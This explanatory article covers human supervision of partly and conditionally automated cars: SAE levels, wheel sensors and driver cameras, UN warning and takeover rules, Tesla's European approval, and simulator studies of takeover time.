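# Human supervision of automated cars: hands on the wheel, takeover times, and telling from outside whether a car is driving itself

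## What the driver of a partly automated car has to do

Driving automation uses sensors and software to steer a car and control its speed over a sustained stretch of road. In most cars that have it, a person must still supervise, which means watching the road, judging whether the car is driving properly and taking the controls if it is not. A few systems drive unsupervised under set conditions and return control to the person when those conditions end. Robotaxis have no driver. Researchers who study the people in these cars measure where they look, what they do with their hands and how quickly they can resume driving. Others study how pedestrians and nearby drivers see these cars, since it can matter a good deal to them whether the person behind the wheel is driving.

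### A motorway drive in one car

According to BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*, the BMW 7 Series sold in Germany in 2024 was the first car approved to combine a Level 2 system for motorway speeds, the Highway Assistant, with a Level 3 system for traffic jams, the Personal Pilot. Suppose an owner whose car has both systems sets off from Munich.

On the slip road, the owner steers and works the pedals, so the owner is driving and must notice if a lorry ahead brakes. The car may brake by itself in an emergency, but this momentary intervention does not change who is driving.

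On a stretch where a barrier separates the carriageways, a driver can switch on BMW's Highway Assistant, which steers and controls the speed at up to 130 km/h. The driver may then take both hands off the wheel. When the car suggests a lane change, the driver can approve it by glancing at the door mirror. The driver must still follow the traffic, be able to steer again at any moment, and spot hazards such as a mattress in the lane, whether or not the car detects them. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the driver remains responsible throughout, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

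Then the traffic thickens and the speed drops below 60 km/h. The driver turns on the Personal Pilot, which takes over the driving. The driver may now look away from the road, answer messages or stream a film, and the car has to detect the stationary van ahead and brake for it. The driver's only remaining duty is to stay available. BMW expects drivers to resume control within a few seconds of a prompt, for example at roadworks.

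At the roadworks, the car signals the driver to take over, and the driver puts the phone down, looks up, takes the wheel and steers through the narrowed lanes. If the driver had not responded, the car would have needed a last resort. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives stopping in the lane as an example. Past the roadworks, the traffic speeds up and the driver switches the Highway Assistant back on. Both hands are off the wheel again, as they were in the jam, but this time the driver must not watch a film.

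### The levels, and what they attach to

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the numbered levels of automation for the car industry. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the car controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task under set conditions, and the person must take over when asked. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS).

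The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026) reproduces SAE's wording for the public: people using a Level 2 feature are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and people using a Level 3 feature are not driving "even if you are seated in 'the driver's seat'". At Level 4 nobody has to watch for hazards or take over, so takeover times don't apply. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, which fits a robotaxi carrying passengers around a city. Level 5 extends this to all roads and conditions.

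The SAE level applies to the feature running at a given moment, so the 7 Series in the example operated at Levels 0, 2 and 3 within one morning. SAE assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of what people actually do. In its own example, a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Likewise, a car running a Level 2 feature remains at Level 2 even if the driver trusts it enough to watch a film.

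A car's operating mode, then, is the answer to the question of who or what is controlling it right now: a person, a driver-assistance system or an automated driving system. (Older studies often write "driving mode" or "self-driving", both of which ISO and SAE now list as deprecated terms.)

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found that their understanding of it falls short of the clarity it offers. Manufacturers also market grades that the scale does not contain. heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, a German news report from early 2026, describes BMW and Mercedes moving to "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" systems, in which the driver remains fully responsible.

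Both companies made that move while withdrawing Level 3. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for the Personal Pilot and dropped it from the facelifted 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand; Mercedes had already removed its equivalent from the revised S-Class. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that the position was unchanged in November 2026, although BMW is still developing the technology. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes the same retreat from Level 3 alongside the advance of robotaxis. The jam in the example is therefore already somewhat dated. The new 7 Series can do much of the driving, but the driver has to supervise it the whole time.

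### Hands, eyes and understanding

"Paying attention" covers at least three separate things, and studies of drivers often measure only one of them.

A driver's hands are on the wheel when they hold or touch the rim so that the driver can steer at once, and off the wheel when they lie in the lap, rest on the armrest or hold a cup. Hands can also be near the wheel, close to the rim without gripping it, a position many wheel sensors cannot distinguish from hands in the lap. Some partial automation is hands-on and some, including the Highway Assistant, is hands-free, but both kinds require the driver to watch the road.

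The second matter is where the driver looks, which need not depend on what the hands are doing. A driver can grip the wheel firmly while reading a phone propped behind it, or sit with folded arms and watch every car in sight.

Understanding is harder to measure. Psychologists call it situation awareness, a concept that Mica Endsley introduced. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as perception, comprehension and projection. On a motorway this might mean seeing brake lights three cars ahead, realising that the lane is coming to a halt, and expecting the van alongside to pull into the gap. A driver may look straight at the brake lights and get no further than perceiving them. Eye-tracking studies link attention to the road before a takeover with better awareness and preparedness, as the paper notes, so gaze is still worth recording. The paper also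 reports that bodily signals such as heart rate can reveal a change in readiness while visible behaviour stays the same.

Detecting a driver's hands on the wheel is easy, but measuring whether the driver understands the situation is hard, so it is tempting to use the first as a proxy for the second. A sensor in the steering wheel rim can detect a hand, but not whether the driver is aware of a nearby van. Carmakers' checks on drivers constantly run into this problem.

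### Takeovers and how researchers time them

A takeover is the change from automated to manual control, whether the car or the driver initiates it. A takeover request is the car's signal for the driver to take control, usually some mixture of a light or message, a sound and a vibration. A Level 3 car is expected to give this signal, since the driver may be looking elsewhere. A Level 2 car may not give one, because the driver is responsible for noticing the problem.

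Takeover time is the interval from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first deliberate input through the steering wheel or pedals. Studies differ, however, on when it ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and started from an international standard under which takeover time runs until "the start of manual driving", a phrase researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop measuring when the driver is physically back at the controls, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first meaningful steering or braking, commonly a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

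Liang and colleagues chose the second reading, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another. That movement is closer to a reflex. The time to a deliberate input varies much more, so it is a better measure of how hard the situation was. Even so, a startled driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees before working out what is wrong.

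Not all studies define "takeover time" the same way. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses it for the time between the driver taking control and the collision, and uses "takeover reaction time" for what most other studies call takeover time. Anyone comparing numbers across studies has to check the definitions first.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment when the car would reach the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. Time to collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose a car is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) and comes up behind a lorry doing 20 m/s. The gap is 60 m and it is closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is

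60 m ÷ 10 m/s = 6 s.

If the car issues a takeover request at that instant, the time budget is also 6 seconds. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to start steering, the gap will have shrunk to 35 m by then, leaving 3.5 seconds to brake or change lanes. If the lorry is stationary, the 60 m gap closes at 30 m/s and the budget is 2 seconds. Unless the car brakes by itself, it reaches the lorry before the driver starts steering.

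The time budget and the time to collision are equal here, but they are different quantities. The time budget is a single figure, set by when the system issues the takeover request. Time to collision changes from moment to moment and has no finite value when the gap is not closing. A time budget can also run out when there is nothing to hit, for example when a Level 3 system reaches the end of the stretch of road on which it can operate.

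Liang and colleagues split the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer, which is 3.5 seconds in the first case, and argue that the buffer deserves as much thought as the takeover time. If the budget is too short, drivers have no time left to manoeuvre after taking over. If it is very long, they may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

Some takeover requests come too late for a distracted driver to respond. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety*, in scenarios where the cars drifted out of their lane, one car requested a takeover on average 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A driver can't put down a phone and take over in half a second. To keep those cars in their lane, a driver would have had to watch continuously and notice the drift before the request came.

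### Why watching is hard

"Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and flight decks, argues that designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave people to monitor the machine and deal with whatever it cannot. These people then lose practice in the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Better automation makes both problems worse, because it gives the supervisor less to do and fewer chances to practise.

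The half-hour figure goes back to Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war research on radar operators, in which volunteers watched a clock-like dial for a rare, irregular jump of the pointer. They missed more of the jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* summarises later work, which found that most of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes and that performance levels off over the next 30 to 90. The decrement is most likely in tasks that demand little of the watcher and in which the signal is rare, such as supervising a competent car on an empty motorway.

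*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes people in this state as prone to distraction and drowsiness, and likely to stop monitoring and do something else. Phone use at Level 2 is therefore partly a result of the task itself, which weakens any safety plan that consists of telling drivers to concentrate.

It is less clear how far the laboratory result applies to cars. Mackworth's volunteers waited for one defined event on a bare dial, whereas a road keeps changing and a driver can talk, look around or switch the system off for a while. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the driver's change of role from operator to supervisor, and points out that automated lane and distance keeping may help when poor visibility or congestion would otherwise overload the driver. However, Azimi and colleagues cite evidence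 that prolonged passive monitoring slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when automation fails. It seems safe to accept that prolonged monitoring makes drivers worse at supervising, but recordings of ordinary drivers are needed to measure how much worse in ordinary driving.

At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road, which removes the original problem of staying vigilant. But a driver who has to take back control after watching a film has little idea of what surrounds the car, and must work it out within the time budget.

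### Who outside the car needs to know the mode

The operating mode also matters to people outside the car. A police officer who sees a driver watching a film in a German traffic jam cannot tell from that alone whether anything is wrong. German rules permit the film if a Level 3 system is running within its speed limit, but a driver using a Level 2 system still has to supervise the car.

When other drivers know whether a car is driving itself, they use that to predict what it will do next. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a study for the US road safety regulator, point out that some cars under an automated driving system keep to speed limits, stop fully at stop signs and slow for yellow lights where many people would not. They mention early indications that such cars may be hit from behind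 more often, perhaps because the driver following expects them to behave differently. For their experiment they needed a car that looked automated. They used a Cadillac with a hands-free Level 2 system, partly because having the driver's hands off the wheel would help it look automated, although the driver was supervising the whole time.

Pedestrians and cyclists have a more immediate use for knowing whether a car is driving itself. Someone waiting to cross often looks for a sign that the driver has seen them. This makes sense at Level 2, because the driver is responsible for stopping. When an automated driving system is in control, looking at the person in the driver's seat is a poor way to judge whether the car will yield, because that person may be reading while the car is about to yield.

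To judge what a driver could have done before a crash, investigators need to know which system was running in the seconds before impact, whether it issued a takeover request, and how much time was left when it did. The mode at the moment of impact is not enough, because a driver who grabbed the wheel half a second before hitting a barrier was technically driving manually when the car hit it.

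## How a car checks its driver: wheel sensors, cameras and warnings

A partly automated car steers just as well when nobody is watching the road, until it meets something it cannot handle. Manufacturers therefore fit sensors to check on the driver and warnings for a driver who seems to have stopped supervising. Most systems use sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver, according to *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a survey report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund.

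### What each sensor measures

A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel. Cars with electric power steering already have one, because the motor adjusts its help to the driver's effort, so using it to check for hands is cheap. A person holding the wheel while the car steers itself tends to pull or resist slightly, and the software treats that force as evidence of a hand. A hand hovering just off the rim exerts no force, and one resting on it may exert almost none, particularly on a straight road. The sensor can therefore miss a resting hand, and an attentive driver may be reminded to hold the wheel when they already are.

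A capacitive sensor detects touch. The rim contains a conductive layer, and a hand changes its electrical capacitance, much as a finger does on a phone screen. This sensor detects a hand resting on the wheel, which a torque sensor misses. A thick glove can weaken the signal, and the sensor will usually miss a hand held near the wheel, although that driver could grip it in a fraction of a second. Neither wheel sensor detects where the driver is looking.

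To check where the driver is looking, the car needs a cabin camera, usually on the steering column or near the mirror. Software finds the driver's face and estimates which way the head is turned, where the eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed. Infrared lighting lets the camera work at night. Low sun, hard shadows and reflections off glasses can still spoil the picture, and some sunglasses block infrared light, so the software has to rely on the head alone. This is less reliable because a driver can look down at a phone in their lap while hardly moving their head.

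The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for approving Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The car must at least detect gaze, but it may use head posture when it cannot determine gaze or when that would detect a lapse sooner. A driver counts as looking away when their gaze or head points away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer specifies those areas but may not include the dashboard, so a driver who looks at the instruments for too long counts as looking away.

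To count as attentive again, the driver must look back for at least 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a blink. Someone reading a message in short glances could easily meet that requirement, so the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look back or warning the driver immediately. If the camera temporarily loses track of the driver's eyes, the system may keep steering but must not take the car out of its lane.

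Cameras cannot detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

In an IIHS survey of more than 1,000 US drivers, majorities said they would be comfortable with wheel sensors, with a camera tracking their hands and with a camera tracking their gaze. Those most comfortable with monitoring tended to say it would make them feel safer. Drivers may find warnings more annoying in daily use than they expect when answering a survey, but the result gives manufacturers little reason to leave out cameras for fear of putting off customers.

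### From the first reminder to a standstill

Suppose a driver using a Level 2 system on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) looks down at a phone and does not look up again. Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each warning.

Within 5 seconds of the driver looking down, the car must issue an "eyes on request", a visual message normally accompanied by sound or vibration. Within another 3 seconds it must intensify the request, now with compulsory sound or vibration. No more than 5 seconds later, it must issue a direct control alert, which instructs the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and the speed, at once. If the driver still does nothing, the car must start its response to an unavailable driver within 10 seconds of the first intensified warning, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked down.

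The car then brings itself to a safe stop. If the system can change lanes with the driver's confirmation, it must also be able to change lanes during this stop on a motorway, moving towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe.

Letting go of the wheel starts a slower sequence of warnings than looking away does. The first "hands on request" is due after 5 seconds and can be visual only. The car may delay it by up to 5 more seconds while the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. The following table shows the latest permitted time for each step, calculated by adding up UNECE's limits from the moment the driver looks away or lets go.

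| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | none specified | none specified |
| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

These limits apply above 10 km/h. A manufacturer may warn sooner, skip a step or begin with a stronger warning. The car must not begin a lane change or any other manoeuvre while a warning is showing.

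The lockout rule is fairly lenient. Manufacturers must have a way to disable the system until the next engine start when a driver is persistently inattentive, but the regulation requires this lockout only after the car has begun its unavailable-driver response more than once. Under the rule, a driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car started to stop itself, and still be allowed to switch the system back on.

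At 30 m/s, the car can travel 150 m before it must show the first eyes-on request, and 540 m before it must begin stopping. In the earlier example, a car closing on a slower lorry was 6 seconds from collision. If the driver had looked away at that moment and the car had failed to react, the first request could have come 1 second before impact. These warnings can cut short a long spell of inattention, but they come too late to help with a hazard that appears just after the driver looks away. How well they shorten long spells depends on how people respond to them over weeks of use.

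### Hands-free systems

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 had no rules for hands-free driving, only blank paragraphs reserved for them. In a hands-free car, the wheel sensor no longer triggers a reminder whenever the driver lets go, so the car checks the driver mainly by camera.

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped roads while a camera follows their head and eyes. A driver using either system may fold their arms as long as they watch the traffic. In a hands-on car that meets the UN limits, the same driver would get a reminder within 10 seconds, and the car would begin to stop within 30 if they ignored it. A car with a camera should warn a driver who holds the wheel but looks at a phone, though that driver could pass the check in an older car with only a torque sensor. Tesla's Autopilot relied on steering torque for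 years, and doubts about whether its checks on drivers were adequate led to a US recall.

Hands-free motorway driving reached Europe before Tesla's latest system did. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, BMW has approval for it, and so does Ford for BlueCruise. Ford obtained its approval through Article 39, the EU's exemption procedure for technology that existing rules do not cover.

The UN rules have since moved in the same direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 was adopted. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, the amendments let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, while it checks that the driver is looking ahead. Drivers may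 take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads. A separate proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars stop asking drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the draft but thought that the hands-off provisions and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

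ETSC objects that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act, and that better systems make drivers less attentive. The regulation itself acknowledges the first point. But that point is a weaker argument against hands-free driving in particular, because a hand on the wheel doesn't prove the driver is ready either. A hands-free car does lose a second signal that doesn't depend on the camera, and its driver has to reach farther for the wheel in an emergency. More of the drivers surveyed by IIHS preferred hands-on lane centring than hands-free, and some who wanted hands-free said it would give them more opportunity to do other things while driving.

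### Tesla's approval in Europe

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, on 10 April 2026. The approval came under Regulation 171 after 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). Despite its name, FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system, and RDW stresses that a car using it is not self-driving.

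The European version uses sensors to check that the driver is watching the road and that their hands are, in RDW's words, "available to take over the steering wheel". The hands do not have to touch the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a series of signals, and the driver has to show that they are paying attention. If the inattention persists, the car temporarily locks them out of the system.

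"Available" is hard for a car to measure. It presumably covers hands near the wheel, which wheel sensors generally miss. Six days after the approval, the safety council ETSC asked RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) how the car determines availability, whether one free hand is enough, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. It also asked for evidence on how hands-off driving affects reaction times.

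After a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and RDW's review of Tesla's data. But it did not explain how the car assesses hands, and it noted that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information that RDW cannot always release. It also softened RDW's April claim that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, saying instead that it was "at least as safe".

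According to the same document, nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". This is mildly reassuring, but it is only about 600 km per car, and RDW does not specify how much of that distance the cars covered with the system switched on, or what would count as a relevant incident. People in rich countries drive well over 100 million kilometres for every road death, so we would expect 24 million without one even from a system somewhat worse than an ordinary driver. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should in time produce a more informative record.

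Other countries could accept the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so by September, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). By early December, nearly a dozen countries had joined the Netherlands, most of them smaller states, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026, from Reuters).

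The larger countries bargained harder, and under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change that RDW approved in November. Germany's transport minister had backed EU-wide approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). On 2 December, *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported that the European Commission still wanted safety-related changes before any approval across the EU. France announced its support on 4 December.

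Member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal reports that a rejection would also invalidate Tesla's national approvals already in force.

### Tesla's software in the United States

American Teslas run different software, and RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable. In the US, a manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. Under Tesla's US manual, the driver is responsible throughout, and the car tracks the driver's eyes, head movement and steering input, according to Popa. Some owners deliberately defeat these checks.

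Popa also describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people sleeping or not paying attention in the driver's seat of a Tesla. Owners had posted 17 of the videos in 2026. NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. The videos prove that the monitoring can fail, but not how often it does, since people choose what to film and post. The findings prompted Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, to ask the transport secretary whether the cabin camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses.

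Krishnamoorthi also objected that when the car detects a drowsy driver, its message may encourage them to "stay focused with FSD". Popa reports that the congressman thought this raised "a fundamentally different safety question" from the camera's reliability. The objection seems sound, since a driver who is falling asleep needs to stop and rest.

### Level 3: checking that the driver can come back

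A Level 3 car must check that someone is in the driver's seat, awake and able to take over. A gaze check like the one in Regulation 171 would make no sense, because a Level 3 driver may watch a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, raised from 60 km/h in the original version.

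The car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the past 30 seconds, it must give a distinctive warning, and if they are still missing 15 seconds later, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep could go 45 seconds before the demand came, although the car may act sooner.

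When the car issues a transition demand, it must switch off any entertainment on its own screens. It keeps driving and must intensify the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre": it stops with its hazard lights on, in its lane or in a safer place if it can reach one. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. After such a stop, the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

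When the car demands that the driver take over, the driver can do so by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If they only hold the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it ends the demand, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors.

The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 work differently from the times in Regulation 171. At Level 2 the rules limit how long a driver may be inattentive before the car reacts. At Level 3 they guarantee the driver a minimum time to respond before the car gives up and stops. When the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, as at a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to come to a standstill before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) with braking at 4 m/s², the limit that the United Nations rules set for a normal stop of this kind,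 the distance is

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 m.

At 60 km/h it is about 200 m. If something unforeseen happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and may then need to brake or swerve by itself well before the 10 seconds are up.

### China's mandatory standards

China is introducing mandatory rules on both sides of the line between Levels 2 and 3. The Level 2 standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided systems, and sets requirements for data recording and user training. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, gives its number as GB 47955-2026.

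The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that a system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver, and that manufacturers must submit full safety documentation before launching a model. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the parts supplier Valeo's China business, told them that the standard sets strict rules for monitoring takeovers and notifying users. Gu expects the rules to curb misuse and make it clearer whether the person or the car is responsible.

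## Takeover time in driving simulators

A rule about how early a car must issue a takeover request depends on accurate estimates of how long drivers take to respond. Most of these estimates come from driving simulators, where researchers can safely put the same crashed car in front of every participant at the same distance. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) brought together 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and only five of them used a real car.

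### The standard experiment

Most experiments follow a similar course. The participant first takes a practice drive to learn how to switch the automation on and off and what a takeover request looks and sounds like. The main drive usually takes place on a simulated motorway at more than 100 km/h. The participant switches on the automation, lets go of the wheel and turns to a side task. One common laboratory task is searching a screen for a target among similar shapes. In other experiments, participants read a magazine, write an email or play a game. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that 16 used games.

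After several minutes, the car issues the takeover request, most often a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. At about the same time, a hazard appears, such as a crashed car blocking the lane. The researchers set the time budget by choosing how far away the hazard is when the request is issued. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 takeover studies in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (2019) and found that the most common time budget was 7 seconds.

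The driver then looks up from the task, finds the road, and moves hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, while working out what is wrong and what to do about it. Next, the driver starts to brake or steer, and makes corrections after seeing how well it is working. McDonald and colleagues describe the physical, visual and mental preparation as happening in parallel, so the driver can't act until the slowest of the three is finished. For instance, a driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food.

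Researchers can measure takeover time to any of these points. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues timed the first deliberate braking and steering of drivers who had 5 or 7 seconds to take over. In 2014, Gold and Bengler reported when drivers with the same two time budgets first looked at the road and when their hands touched the wheel.

| Average time from the request until the driver ... | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
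|---|---|---|
| looks at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| touches the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| brakes deliberately | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| steers deliberately | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

When drivers have 7 seconds to take over, they have their hands back on the wheel in less than 2 seconds but do not start to steer round the obstacle until almost 2 seconds after that.

The takeover continues until the driver has completed the manoeuvre and settled the car in its lane. McDonald and colleagues describe an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the automation switched off without a takeover request while drivers were looking away. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

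### Five seconds or seven

Gold and colleagues recruited 32 BMW employees with an average age of 27.6. The participants sat in a full-size car on a moving platform while the automation drove at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it issued a request. The participants did the search task on a tablet in 30-second periods. Half held the tablet, and the others used one in the centre console.

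The takeover request came after about 14 minutes on average. As it sounded, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right-hand lane. The crash was 5 seconds ahead for half the participants and 7 seconds ahead for the rest, or about 167 m and 233 m at 120 km/h. The driver could stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. Each participant met the crash only once, so nobody could improve with practice. The researchers excluded four people who had paid extra attention to the scene, which left 15 in the 5-second group and 13 in the 7-second group.

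Drivers given 7 seconds to take over braked about a second later than drivers given 5, but still had 3.9 seconds left when they braked, compared with 2.9. They used about half of the extra time to decide and kept the other half for the manoeuvre. Drivers given 5 seconds relied more on the brake, and three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. With either 5 or 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some drivers might have hit a car if one had been in their blind spot.

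A comparison group drove the same road manually and came upon the same crash without a warning. These drivers reacted in about half the time and handled the car much more gently. With the 5-second budget, accelerations averaged 6.81 m/s² for drivers taking over from automation and 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers. With 7 seconds, they averaged 5.67 and 1.78 m/s².

The difference between 6.81 and 5.67 could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that distracted drivers take over roughly than that they take over more smoothly when given 7 seconds instead of 5. It also cannot separate the effect of automation from that of the tablet, because the manual drivers had been paying attention to the road. After exclusions, only five manual drivers remained in the 5-second comparison.

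Seven seconds nevertheless became something of a convention. Eriksson (2017) suggests in the doctoral thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* that later researchers took the figure from this experiment and from earlier work by Damböck, who had tested 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

### Taking over with nothing in the way

Many real takeovers should be less urgent than this, because a car that knows its route can request a takeover well before its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 papers and found that research had concentrated on urgent takeovers, so they ran an experiment with no hazard and no deadline.

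Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a stationary simulator built from a Jaguar XJ, at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway with moderate traffic. On one drive they monitored the automation, and on another they read *National Geographic*. A synthetic voice and a dashboard symbol prompted them every 30 to 45 seconds, alternately to resume control and to hand it back, so each drive included about a dozen takeovers. The experimenters told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

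The drivers' takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Reading a magazine slowed the median takeover by about 1.5 seconds, from 4.57 seconds when they were monitoring to 6.06 seconds. Both medians were longer than the 2.47 seconds in the papers that Eriksson and Stanton had reviewed. The 25.7-second takeover came from a drive without a magazine, and the slowest takeover by a reader took 21.0 seconds. A person who waits that long on a clear road could probably have taken over sooner. They may be letting a lorry go past, or may see no reason to hurry.

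Eriksson argues that designing for the median driver excludes much of the public. Ergonomists normally try to accommodate everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also quotes Eriksson as warning that if carmakers give only 7 seconds' notice of a routine takeover, drivers may swerve or brake harshly and endanger others. The experiment did not test this, since it had no short-notice condition, but it is a reasonable inference from how Gold's participants behaved.

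### What 129 experiments have in common

Zhang and colleagues collected every suitable experiment they could find, including those in theses and conference posters, in which people took over from Level 2 automation or above. They left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so their results apply to drivers who start with their hands off it. The 129 experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

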